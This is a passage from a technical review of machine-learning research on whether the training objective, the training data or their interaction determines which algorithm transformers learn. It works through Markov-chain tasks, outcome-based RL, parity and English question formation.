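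Just above $K_1^*$, networks reached G₂ but eventually moved to M₂, because stored probabilities give a lower loss on the training chains. The delay before this switch grew rapidly with $K$. Gibson and colleagues fitted the delay as proportional to $1/(K_2^*-K)^2$, which becomes infinite at a second threshold, $K_2^*$, that they estimated at about 7,000 chains. Above that, the network should generalise indefinitely. They did not observe this threshold directly, and a separate extrapolation, from the share of chains that networks had memorised, put it at about 5,000.

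The second threshold probably reflects how many chains the network can store. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, the threshold rose roughly exponentially with the size of the summary, up to a point. It fell by a factor of ten when the researchers removed a layer from the part that turns the summary into predictions.

The simplified circuit also complicates the link between mechanism and generalisation. It has no induction head, and it memorised the chains when there were few of them, but with enough chains and a large enough summary it approached the accuracy of G₂ on new chains. More diverse data made this kind of circuit robust without replacing it, as the division-of-labour view would predict, whereas in the full transformer more diverse data led to a different circuit.

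The transient phase in Gibson and colleagues' networks shows that early success alone doesn't make a network keep a strategy, since they abandoned a successful one when another gave a lower loss. SP-RW kept its path-dependent strategy after long training on random walks, but that strategy already worked almost perfectly on the new task, so there was little to gain from another.

### What a fixed objective leaves unmeasured

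The copying, graph and Markov-chain experiments are strong evidence against a general division of labour. Changing the data changed the procedure the network learned, even though the loss stayed the same. In the copying experiments, an induction head searches by content, while a positional shortcut searches by position. These methods differ at least as much as storing coordinates and recomputing them from direction tokens, a difference the grid argument attributes to the objective, so the fact that both methods copy is not a good reason to treat them as the same type of strategy.

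The same experiments can't show that the data matter more than the objective, because none of the comparisons between datasets varied the objective. The taxi benchmark allows a rough comparison across studies. With random turns replacing three-quarters of the model's choices, Vafa and colleagues found that training on random walks instead of shortest paths raised the share of valid routes from 0 to 74 per cent. Teoh and colleagues kept the random walks and changed the objective, which raised the share from 85 to 95 per cent. The effect of the data looks much larger, but Teoh and colleagues' next-token model left little room for improvement. They also used a different architecture, trained for longer, and tested journeys of at most 50 steps instead of 100. These figures don't show how much a new objective would help a model trained only on shortest paths.

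In the graph task, changing the objective might replace changing the data. Distant pairs encourage the degree heuristic only because they count in the loss. Masking every connected pair more than $3^L$ steps apart from the loss would remove this effect while keeping all the large graphs in the training set. If the theory is right, the network should then learn the path-finding algorithm from the same data that otherwise lead it to the heuristic.

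Gibson and colleagues' own theory gives a reason to expect the objective to affect their first threshold, $K_1^*$. For a simplified transformer and sequences of length $N$, they predict that the time the induction head takes to form is proportional to $N/\log N$ if the loss scores only the final prediction, and to $2N/(\log N)^2$ if it scores the prediction at every position. At a length of 256, scoring every position would cut the time to roughly a third. They caution that the formulas don't carry over to more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings. But if $K_1^*$ depends on which circuit forms first, and scoring more positions speeds up memorisation less than it speeds up the induction head, the number of chains needed for generalisation would depend on which tokens the loss includes.

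## The case that objective and data act together

If the number of Markov chains a network needs depends on which tokens the loss includes, neither the objective nor the data alone determines which algorithm the network learns. The interaction position is that this holds for transformers in general. Part of the case for it is conceptual, since it is often unclear whether an experimenter has changed the objective or the data, and any ranking of the two depends on the conditions compared. The rest comes from proofs and experiments in which changing one factor has a large effect or none, depending on the other.

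### Where the objective ends and the data begin

Loss masking looks like a pure change of objective, because the training sequences stay the same. But one can also write the loss by grouping together all the points in the data that share a context $c$, meaning the same tokens so far:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_c f(c)\,w(c)\sum_x p_D(x\mid c)\,\big(-\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big)$$

Here $f(c)$ is how often the context occurs, $w(c)$ is the weight on predicting the token after it, and $p_D(x\mid c)$ is how often token $x$ follows it in the data. The frequency and the weight appear only as a product. Masking a context by setting its weight to zero therefore has the same effect on the loss as using a dataset with no predictions in that context, and in both cases nothing trains the network to predict what usually comes next there. The mask is part of the objective if the unit of data is a whole sequence,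 and part of the data if the unit is a single prediction.

The effect of a mask also depends on what it covers. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on strings of random bits and masked those bits. No network can predict a random bit better than chance, so this mask removed nothing the network could have learned. Masking the grid walks changed the objective in the same way, but it could remove a reason to build a map, because naming a revisited place can require knowing where the walker is.

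### Reinforcement learning as a change of data

The overlap is larger when the new objective is outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model's own answers only if they are correct. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. RL maximises the probability of success,

$$q_\theta(x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

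The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla q_\theta(x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Only correct answers remain in this sum. Their probabilities add up to $q_\theta(x)$, so dividing by $q_\theta(x)$ turns them into a proper distribution, $\pi_\theta^+$, which describes the model's answers when it is right. This gives

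$$\nabla q_\theta(x)=q_\theta(x)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta^+}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The average on the right is the update that supervised fine-tuning would make if the training examples were the model's own correct answers. The left-hand side, called the policy gradient, is that update multiplied by the probability of success.

Suppose a model solves an equation by factorising in 30 per cent of its attempts, solves it by trial and error in 10 per cent, and fails in the rest. The RL update is 0.4 times the update from imitating a dataset with three solutions by factorising for every one by trial and error. A textbook might solve the same equation only with the quadratic formula. Switching from imitating the textbook to RL would replace every solution in the training data, and if the model never uses the formula, RL would supply no examples of it.

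The dataset also changes as the model does. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves a version of the identity and shows that it holds only while the answers come from the current model. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, draws new answers before each update. If an engineer makes several updates on one batch of correct answers, only the first follows the policy gradient, and the later ones are ordinary supervised steps towards a fixed target. On this account, RL with a 0-or-1 reward differs from supervised fine-tuning on filtered answers mainly in how often new answers are drawn from the model. Practical RL algorithms usually also subtract an average reward, which gives wrong answers a negative weight, but *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) notes that this leaves the expected update unchanged as long as the answers come from the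 current model.

When there are many questions, the factor $q_\theta(x)$ gives more weight to those the model already tends to get right, whereas with only one it just changes the size of the step. If the model succeeds on an easy question 80 per cent of the time and on a hard one 2 per cent of the time, a hundred attempts at each give about 80 correct answers to the easy question and two to the hard one. An engineer might prefer to keep sampling until each question has ten correct answers. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that this choice about data collection also changes the objective, because fine-tuning on such a sample maximises the logarithm of the success probability. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the gradient of that objective, which has an extra factor of $1/q_\theta(x)$ that cancels the extra weight on easy questions.

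The identity explains why comparisons of supervised fine-tuning and RL in large language models rarely hold the data fixed. But the objective can sometimes change without changing the data. Dedieu and colleagues changed how far ahead their networks had to predict while keeping the walks the same. Calling this a change of objective is a clear convention, and the result doesn't depend on it.

### How the range tested changes the answer

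Even where the objective and the data are separate factors, there may be no general answer to which has the stronger effect. The OOD accuracies in this table are invented.

| | Diverse data | Moderately diverse data | Narrow data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective A | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Objective B | 30% | 25% | 10% |

Suppose a researcher compares objectives A and B using only two kinds of data, narrow and diverse. Switching from narrow to diverse data adds 80 points under A and 20 under B, so the average effect of data is 50 points. Switching from B to A adds 60 points with diverse data and none with narrow data, so the average effect of the objective is 30 points. The researcher concludes that data matter more than the objective.

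A colleague tests diverse and moderately diverse data instead. The data effects average 7.5 points (10 and 5) and the objective effects average 57.5 (60 and 55), so the colleague concludes that the objective matters far more. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and both studies use the same networks trained on diverse data.

Whether better data help more under A or under B also depends on whether gains are measured as differences or ratios. Going from moderately diverse to diverse data raises accuracy by more points under A than under B, but it multiplies accuracy by 1.125 under A and by 1.2 under B.

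The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general argument in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), which discusses attempts to divide differences between people into shares due to genes and to environment. If the effect of a gene depends on the environment, those shares depend on which genes and environments the population contains. Lewontin compared the problem to two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each has laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks doesn't measure who contributed more.

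In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star results, the effect of the objective depended on the data. On graphs with two arms, teacherless training raised GPT-2 Large's accuracy from chance to near-perfect when the arms had five nodes, but lowered it from chance to zero when they had twenty. The two effects, each of about 50 points, almost cancel, so the average effect of the objective is less than one point. These scores measure whether the network learned the task at all, not how robust it was.

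### Simple examples and outcome rewards

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied what data RL needs to produce a generalisable procedure. In their chain task, the input lists the connections of two separate chains in arbitrary order and then names a starting node. For example, if the chains are 4→7→2→9 and 5→1→8→3 and the starting node is 7, the model has to answer 9, the last node of the chain that contains 7. It can write other nodes first, and its answer ends as soon as it writes the last node of either chain. The reward is 1 if that node is correct and 0 otherwise, whatever came before it.

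Ran-Milo and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can name the last node for chains of every length without first generating intermediate nodes. But the reward doesn't determine how the model reaches the last node. A one-layer transformer can follow the chain forwards, one node at a time. It can also move mostly backwards and occasionally forwards, and still earn almost the full reward as long as it hardly ever crosses to the other chain.

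The data condition concerns how far the start is from the end. If each chain has $n$ nodes and $Q(k)$ is the share of training examples that start at the $k$-th node, the $s$-simplicity mass is

$$\sum_{k=n-s}^{n-1}Q(k)$$

This is the share of examples that need at most $s$ forward steps. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove two results about it:

- **With simple examples.** Suppose that a share $c>0$ of the examples need at most $s$ steps, where $s$ stays fixed as the chains get longer. Then after a training time of order $n^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$, the model steps forwards with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every node, wherever on the chain it starts.
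- **Without them.** Suppose that every example needs more than some fixed fraction of the chain's length. Then the model's answers remain almost exactly as they were before training, until a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

The first result also requires that no examples have a difficulty between $s$ steps and a fixed fraction of the chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this requirement is a by-product of their proof method, because training succeeds without it in practice.

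The difference arises because a partly trained model sometimes jumps to an unrelated node, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. Suppose it jumps with probability 0.2 at each step and otherwise moves forwards. From four steps away, it avoids jumping in 41 per cent of attempts and gives the right answer in about 70 per cent. From forty steps away, it almost always jumps, and its answer is right about half the time. Reducing the chance of a jump to 0.19 raises the success rate by about one percentage point on the short problem and by about 0.004 points on the long one. The same small improvement therefore earns about 240 times as much extra reward on the short problem.

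As with the path-star task, a model needs easier versions of the chain task before it can begin to learn the hard one. The proofs assume a one-layer transformer with simplified attention, only part of which changes during training. They also assume that the model initially prefers forward steps to backward ones, so they cover how RL strengthens a weak preference but not how a model acquires it.

To test whether the procedure generalises, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on twelve-node chains, always starting within four steps of the end. They dropped most of the simplifying assumptions and trained all the parameters with REINFORCE. The transformers solved every test problem, including those that started up to eleven steps from the end, and always followed the chain forwards. The longer problems were out of distribution in the number of steps but not in graph size, because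 every chain still had twelve nodes. Training on starts from anywhere on the chain gave slightly worse results, with 99.3 per cent of answers correct and 94.2 per cent of problems solved by forward steps alone.

They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, to solve shuffled systems of equations in which every variable is 0 or 1, so guessing scores 50 per cent. After RL on only the hardest level, level 15, the model scored 52.9 per cent on that level. It scored 96.2 per cent after RL on a mixture of all levels and 91.6 per cent after RL on levels 1 to 10, which excluded the test level. The mixtures were also more varied, so Ran-Milo and colleagues compared two training sets with three levels each. Training on levels 5, 10 and 15 gave 96.8 per cent, while training on levels 13, 14 and 15 gave 52.9 per cent. The improvement seems to have come from the easier examples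 rather than from a larger number of levels. Training on very simple examples alone also failed.

All these experiments use RL, so they show that RL's effect depends on the data, but not that other objectives need the same data. Other objectives probably don't. If the training examples listed every node on the path and next-token prediction scored each one, a forty-step example would contain forty separate lookups, and the signal for each wouldn't fade with distance. Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks learned twenty-node arms almost perfectly when the order of the output made every step a lookup. So simple examples are probably needed only when rewards depend on the final answer alone, which would be a clear interaction between objective and data. But spelled-out solutions are also additional data, so the comparison would again change both the objective and the data.

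### Rare demonstrations of a long method

Tsilivis and colleagues varied both the objective and the data on the parity task, where the input is a string of $d$ bits, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the bits. Each training example is either short, giving only the answer, or long, giving the running products $x_1$, $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_2x_3$ and so on up to the answer. A fraction $p$ of the examples are long.

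Networks learn the long method easily because each running product depends only on the previous product and the next bit. Learning to output the product of 50 bits in one step would take an impractical number of examples. A model trained on next-token prediction therefore imitates the mixture. It gives a long, correct answer with probability $p$ and a short guess otherwise, so its accuracy is $p+(1-p)/2$.

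Often, however, a model always gives its most likely next token, which is called greedy decoding. Tsilivis and colleagues show why this creates a threshold. The first token of a long answer is $x_1$, and a short guess happens to equal $x_1$ half the time, so the model writes $x_1$ with probability $(1+p)/2$. It is then in one of two situations that look identical so far. Either it is at the start of a long answer, which has probability $p$, or it has finished a short one, which has probability $(1-p)/2$. Stopping is more likely than continuing if

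$$\frac{1-p}{2}>p,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p<\frac13$$

Below this threshold, the model always stops after one token and is no more accurate than chance. Above it, the model always uses the long method and is always right. Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified model made of linear predictors, and also found a threshold close to one third in transformers.

RL can move a model across the threshold. The simplest method they used is STaR, which samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones, trains on them by next-token prediction and repeats. All the long answers survive, but only half the short guesses do, so the share of long answers after each round is

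$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This doubles the ratio of long to short answers. The share of long answers rises from 5 per cent to 9.5, 17.4, 29.6 and then 45.7 per cent, crossing the threshold in the fourth round. Randomly deleting half of the short demonstrations from the original data would change the proportions in the same way. RL here amounts to selecting data, with the advantage that nobody needs to know in advance which demonstrations are helpful.

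In experiments with 50-bit strings, transformers trained by next-token prediction reached perfect accuracy when 75 per cent of the demonstrations were long. When only 25 per cent were long, they were still guessing after more than twelve million sequences. Switching these models to RL took them from guessing to 100 per cent after very few further examples. If RL does no harm at the higher share, the results form this grid:

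| | 25% long demonstrations | 75% long demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction only | About 50% | 100% |
| Next-token prediction, then RL | 100% | 100% (assumed) |

The objective and the data each have an average effect of 25 points. Either change alone is enough to solve the problem, and adding the other then has no effect. A larger range of data would change these averages. When 10 per cent of the demonstrations for seven-digit multiplication were long, the transformers never learned the long method, so RL had nothing to amplify. The same happened to some extent when Tsilivis and colleagues switched to RL too early in training.

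The model itself changed less than the jump from 50 to 100 per cent suggests. Before RL, the model trained on 25 per cent long demonstrations could already carry out the long method, and it was right about 62.5 per cent of the time when it sampled its answers instead of decoding greedily. A majority vote over many sampled answers to the same question should therefore have given the right answer without RL. In this task, next-token prediction taught the procedure, the data determined how often the model used it, and RL raised that frequency. The experiment measures generalisation only to new strings no longer than those in training.

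### A formula for memorising and generalising

A more general account would use properties of the strategies themselves to predict which one a network adopts. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes such an account for networks trained on a fixed number of tasks, $D$. In one setting, each task is an urn with its own proportions of coloured balls, and the network sees a series of draws from one urn and must predict the next.

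The network can use either of two strategies, which resemble the ones Gibson and colleagues' networks used. The memorising predictor, $M$, infers which training urn the balls probably came from and uses the proportions stored for that urn. The generalising predictor, $G$, estimates the proportions from the colours drawn so far.

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a weighing of evidence between the two. In Bayesian reasoning, the odds in favour of a hypothesis are its initial odds multiplied by how much better it explains the data than its rival. They assume that the initial odds favour strategies with short descriptions, and that evidence builds up more and more slowly during training. On a logarithmic scale, the odds in favour of memorising after $N$ training steps are then

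$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

$\Delta L(D)$ is the loss of $G$ minus the loss of $M$ on the training tasks, which is normally positive because stored tasks help on those tasks. $\Delta K(D)^\beta$ is the penalty for the extra complexity of memorising:

$$\Delta K(D)^\beta=\ln 2\,\big(K_M^\beta-K_G^\beta\big)$$

Here $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the description lengths of the two predictors in bits, estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run them. The description of $M$ gets longer with every task it has to store. The constants $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the networks' behaviour. Of these, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the build-up of evidence slows, $\gamma$ sets the overall scale of that build-up, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the complexity penalty.

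The network's prediction is then a mixture, $\sigma(\eta)M+(1-\sigma(\eta))G$, where $\sigma(\eta)=1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ turns the log odds into a probability. Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalises. As $N$ grows, the advantage in loss accumulates and the network shifts towards memorising. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time of the change:

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^\beta}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

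The exponent is greater than 1, so this time grows faster than linearly with the complexity penalty. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the penalty would quadruple the time.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants on some combinations of $N$ and $D$ and tested the formula on others, using urns, linear regression and a classification task, and the fit was very good. Across 72 sets of conditions with different network widths, input lengths and task sizes, the average R² was 0.97 for regression, the average rank correlation was 0.97 for urns, and the average agreement was 0.92 for classification. The formula's probability of memorising also correlated at 0.98 or more with a direct measure of how close the network's outputs were to $M$ and $G$. Wider networks memorised more readily, which corresponds to a smaller $\beta$ in the formula.

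This is strong evidence that the formula describes what the networks output, but weaker evidence that it explains why they do so. The researchers supplied the two candidate strategies, so the account can't predict a strategy they didn't include, such as a positional shortcut. It also leaves out how easily training finds each strategy. In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, slowing the formation of the induction head raised the number of chains needed for generalisation. Slowing it presumably doesn't change how well either strategy fits the data or how long its description is, so the formula could match this result only if its constants were refitted.

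Wurgaft and colleagues varied the number of tasks, the length of training and the network, but kept the objective fixed within each setting. Still, their formula implies that the objective and data should interact, because the loss advantage of memorising, $\Delta L$, depends on which predictions are scored. In the urn task, predictions from a count of many draws are nearly as good as predictions from the stored proportions, so memorising has little advantage late in a long sequence. Scoring only the late draws should reduce $\Delta L$ and delay memorisation, provided that the fitted constants stay the same.

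The effect of this change would depend on the number of tasks, and would be largest when the data leave the two strategies nearly balanced. Suppose that the new loss halves the evidence term from 12 to 6. With few tasks and a complexity penalty of 2, the weight on memorising falls only from almost 100 per cent to 98. With more tasks and a penalty of 9, it falls from 95 per cent to 5. With even more tasks and a penalty of 20, it is close to zero under either loss. These numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from the formula.

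### Dominance within a practical range

Someone who gives priority to one factor can accept all of this and still object that interactions often don't matter in practice. If the datasets engineers would realistically use all fall between the moderately diverse and diverse columns of the invented table, the objective has the larger effect. An interaction can also change the size of an effect without changing its direction. More diverse data help under both objectives in that table, so diversifying the data is good advice either way.

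This is a good objection to the claim that neither factor can ever dominate, but it works only if the practical range is specified independently of the results, which may be hard to do. For example, nobody knows how often web text contains a worked solution to a given kind of problem, so it is unclear which side of Tsilivis and colleagues' threshold a language model starts on. The objection also doesn't cover cases like teacherless training on path-star graphs, where the objective that did better on short arms did worse on long ones.

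The claim that objective and data interact is not very informative until someone specifies how, because almost any two factors interact to some degree. The simplicity-mass condition, the one-third threshold and Wurgaft and colleagues' formula are useful because they make falsifiable predictions about where changing the objective or data will have an effect and where it won't.

A factorial experiment, which trains networks under every combination of the chosen objectives and datasets, could test such predictions. For the grid task, two objectives, four kinds of walk and five runs of each combination would require 40 small networks. The report of such an experiment would need to include:

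- the accuracy for every combination, since averages can hide a reversal, with the reasons for choosing that range of datasets;
- the fit to the training data for every combination, to distinguish a brittle procedure from a failure to learn the task;
- the number of examples, scored tokens and updates, and whether each network started from scratch;
- for RL, the answers that the model actually trained on, and the result of supervised training on those same answers;
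- a test of the procedure itself, such as an ablation or a set of inputs on which the candidate procedures disagree.

It would also need enough runs. In a two-by-two design, the interaction is the effect of the objective with one dataset minus its effect with the other. The standard error of this difference is twice that of the average effect, so measuring the interaction equally precisely takes four times as many runs. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, five runs per combination give a standard error of about 7 points for the average effect and 13 for the interaction. An apparent interaction of 20 points could easily be due to chance.

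## English question formation: objective and data tested on one task

English question formation is a good candidate for a factorial experiment because one study has already varied the training objective on this task and another has varied the data. Both studies trained nearly identical transformers, with six layers and eight attention heads per layer, for 300,000 steps on sentences from the same small artificial grammar.

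### Which auxiliary moves to the front

The network reads a statement and writes the matching yes-or-no question. Every verb has an auxiliary (*do*, *does*, *don't* or *doesn't*), and the network has to move one of them to the front. *My walrus does move the dogs that do wait* becomes *Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?*

Two rules give this answer. Under the linear rule, the first auxiliary in the sentence moves. Under the hierarchical rule, which English speakers follow, the main verb's auxiliary moves, wherever it stands. The rules disagree when a relative clause with its own auxiliary follows the subject, as in *My walrus who doesn't sing does move*. The main verb is *move*, so the hierarchical rule gives *Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?* The linear rule gives *Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?*

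The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children learn the hierarchical rule even though they hardly ever hear a question that would rule out the linear one, and concluded that they are born with a bias towards the hierarchical rule. The standard dataset for neural networks recreates this situation. It has 50,000 pairs of a statement and its question, and both rules fit every pair because the subject is never followed by a relative clause. In another 50,000 examples, the network only has to copy the statement. A marker after each statement shows which task to do. The copying examples include statements with a relative clause after the subject, like the one about the singing walrus, so the network sees such statements in training but never the questions made from them.

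The out-of-distribution (OOD) test has 10,000 statements with a relative clause after the subject. Researchers usually check only the first word of the network's question. On this measure, a network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100 per cent, one that follows the linear rule scores 0, and one that guesses among the four auxiliaries scores 25.

First-word scores show only which auxiliary a network puts first, so they are limited evidence that it has learned the hierarchical rule. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, trained small transformers on this dataset and measured the probability of whole questions as well as first words. An ordinary transformer gave the hierarchical rule's first word a higher probability than the linear rule's, but gave the complete linear question a higher probability than the complete hierarchical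 one. When they replaced one attention layer with a layer that simulates a stack, a last-in-first-out memory useful for parsing, the network produced the complete hierarchical question 32 per cent of the time on average. They say that models in earlier work typically scored 0 on this measure. The architecture therefore affects the outcome too.

### Five objectives on the same sentences

Earlier studies of transformers on this task disagreed. Some found that transformers follow the linear rule, while Murty and colleagues found in 2023 that they switch to the hierarchical rule if training continues long after they fit the training data. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, noticed that the first group of studies had trained networks to predict only the question, while Murty and colleagues had trained them to predict the statement as well. They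 compared five objectives:

| Objective | What the loss scores |
|---|---|
| Language modelling | Every token of the statement and the question |
| Sequence-to-sequence | The question only; a separate encoder reads the statement |
| Prefix language modelling | The question only; one network handles both |
| Classification | One choice among the four auxiliaries |
| Cloze completion | Hidden auxiliaries in an otherwise visible question |

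Language modelling here is plain next-token prediction, and prefix language modelling is the same with the statement masked from the loss.

Ahuja and colleagues used the same design for four other tasks: German question formation, turning active sentences into passive ones, changing past-tense verbs to the present, and a simple agreement task in which the network continues *my zebra by the yaks* with *swims* or *swim*. In the last two, the linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun instead of its subject. They ran each combination five times with different random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the examples.

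Nearly all the networks reached about 100 per cent accuracy on familiar sentence types. On the OOD sentences, only language modelling did well on every task, averaging roughly 76 per cent on English questions and on the change of tense, and close to 100 per cent on the other three. Prefix language modelling did well on passives, and sequence-to-sequence training did well on the change of tense, but both did much worse on the other tasks. The sequence-to-sequence models may not have learned the hierarchical rule for tense, because the first noun in the tense data is always the subject, so agreeing with the first noun also works. Linear probes recovered words' grammatical categories with 99 per cent accuracy from the language models, but only 50 per cent from the sequence-to-sequence models.

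Most of these comparisons change more than the objective. The sequence-to-sequence network has an extra six-layer encoder. The classification objective cannot include copying, so those networks trained without the 50,000 copying examples. When Ahuja and colleagues removed the same examples from the language-modelling training data, accuracy on English questions also fell sharply. The classification networks could therefore have failed because of their data.

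The comparison with prefix language modelling is much cleaner, because Ahuja and colleagues let each token use only earlier ones under both objectives. The networks therefore differed only in whether the loss included the statement. With six layers, no prefix model reached 100 per cent on English questions. With twelve layers, three of the five did, and the average was 60 per cent, so the other two must have scored close to zero. On German questions and passives, some prefix models matched language modelling.

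The difference between 60 and 76 per cent is too small to establish an effect. When each run scores close to either 0 or 100 per cent, an average over five runs has a standard error of about 20 points. The 60 per cent is also the best result from a search over depths and other settings, while the 76 per cent comes from the default settings. Across all the tasks, there is fairly good evidence that scoring the statement makes networks more likely to learn the hierarchical rule, but the twelve-layer runs show that they can learn it without scoring the statement.

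### Both rules inside one network

Accuracy on the OOD questions rises long after accuracy on familiar ones, so Ahuja and colleagues looked for signs of both rules inside partly trained language models. They pruned each model by switching off some of its 48 attention heads and leaving the other parameters unchanged. An optimiser chose which heads to keep.

After 15,000 training steps, the full network produced the hierarchical auxiliary on 30 per cent of out-of-distribution (OOD) questions. When the optimiser kept heads that did well on 100 of those questions, the remaining subnetwork scored 100 per cent on the OOD test. When it kept heads that did well on the training data but badly on the 100 questions, the subnetwork scored 0 per cent on the OOD test but still scored 100 per cent on familiar questions.

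Pruning could in principle create the behaviour it seems to reveal. Pruning untrained networks produced only chance accuracy, but a check with different training data was more convincing. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 questions that only the hierarchical rule could explain, trained new networks, and found no linear subnetwork with any of the 128 pruning settings they tried. When they added questions that only the linear rule could explain, they found no hierarchical subnetwork. So pruning doesn't create whichever rule it is used to look for, and ambiguous data seem to let both develop.

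With the original data, a linear subnetwork appeared after about 6,000 steps and a hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5 per cent. Both remained detectable for most of training, even after the full network had mostly adopted the hierarchical rule. Training therefore seems to have changed which subnetwork dominated the output more than it replaced one with the other. But networks with one head per layer averaged about 70 per cent on the OOD test even though pruning found neither subnetwork in them, so this isn't the only way to learn the rule.

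### Whether the hierarchical rule is simpler

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a network tends to learn the hierarchical rule because it gives a simpler account of the data as a whole. Moving the first auxiliary is the simpler rule if the network has to predict only that word. But a network that predicts every word has to model which words can follow which throughout the sentence, and a hierarchical grammar may describe those patterns more briefly.

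They tested this idea on the simple agreement task by writing out competing grammars and scoring each grammar $G$ on the data $D$:

$$\log p(G\mid D)=\log p(G)+\log p(D\mid G)+\text{constant}$$

The first term is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules, and the second for grammars that fit the data better. The hierarchical grammar builds sentences out of nested phrases, while the linear one adds one word at a time and makes each verb agree with the most recent noun. Two further grammars are extremes. One is a list of memorised sentence types (patterns such as determiner, singular noun, verb), and the other allows any kind of word to follow any other.

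| Grammar | 120 types: simplicity | Fit | Total | 12 types: simplicity | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | **−1006** | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| Memorised list | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −51 | −121 | **−172** |

The hierarchical grammar has the best total on the diverse data, and transformers trained on those sentences chose the hierarchical verb form almost every time. The any-order grammar, which contains no agreement rule, has the best total on the data with only 12 types. Transformers trained on those sentences showed no preference for either rule, scoring about 50 per cent, whereas the linear rule would have scored 0.

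The match between the grammars and the networks is suggestive, but it depends on counting each sentence type once. The transformers trained on 50,000 sentences, so each of the 120 types occurred about 400 times. Each repetition adds the fit term again but leaves the simplicity term unchanged. If each type counted about eleven times, the linear grammar would rank above the hierarchical one, and if each counted a hundred times, the memorised list would rank first. With 12 types instead of 120, counting each type twice would be enough to rank the hierarchical grammar first. One reason to count each type once is that repetitions differ only in vocabulary and the grammars are meant to describe structure, but a network's loss does count repetitions.

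Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation, from two datasets. The analysis concerns data diversity and doesn't test their explanation of why the objective matters, because every transformer in it was trained on language modelling.

### Changing the copying examples

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) used language modelling as the objective throughout and varied the data, training with 50 seeds on each dataset. They distinguish two kinds of sentence. In a centre-embedded sentence, a relative clause separates the main subject from its verb, as in the one about the singing walrus. In a right-branching sentence, any such clause comes at the end, as in the one about the waiting dogs.

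A centre-embedded question would reveal which rule is correct, so Qin and colleagues left the 50,000 questions alone and changed only the copying examples.

| Copying examples | Accuracy on OOD questions |
|---|---|
| None | No run learned the hierarchical rule |
| All right-branching | About 25%, the level of guessing |
| 99% right-branching, 1% centre-embedded | 0%: the linear rule, consistently |
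| 10% right-branching, 90% centre-embedded | Stable runs split between 0% and 100% |
| 1% right-branching, 99% centre-embedded | Much less reliably hierarchical than with none |
| All centre-embedded | Strong preference for the hierarchical rule |

All the networks scored 100 per cent on familiar questions. They never saw a centre-embedded question in training, so those that learned the hierarchical rule must have carried something over from copying.

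Qin and colleagues describe right-branching sentences as inducing the linear rule, but with right-branching sentences alone, the networks followed neither rule on the OOD questions. They followed the linear rule only when 500 of the 50,000 copying examples were centre-embedded. A network that has never seen a relative clause after a subject may be unable to process the test sentences, and a few examples might make their form familiar without being enough to favour the hierarchical rule.

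The tense-change task gave a similar result. Centre-embedded and right-branching sentences can both appear in its training examples without revealing the rule, so copying wasn't needed. When only 5 per cent of the sentences were centre-embedded, most networks did worse than chance on right-branching OOD sentences. As the share rose to 50 per cent, most networks came to follow the hierarchical rule on both kinds.

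Mixed data also made training unstable. Qin and colleagues measured OOD accuracy every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes. Loss and accuracy on familiar questions were steady in every run, but in many runs OOD accuracy swung widely, sometimes until the end of training. Runs that stabilised always finished near 0 or 100 per cent. Stable runs were more common when one kind of sentence dominated the mixture. The standard dataset is also a mixture, so an average of 76 per cent over five runs probably doesn't describe a typical network. The coexisting subnetworks are a plausible cause of the swings, since a small shift in the balance between them could change the answer to most OOD questions while barely changing the training loss.

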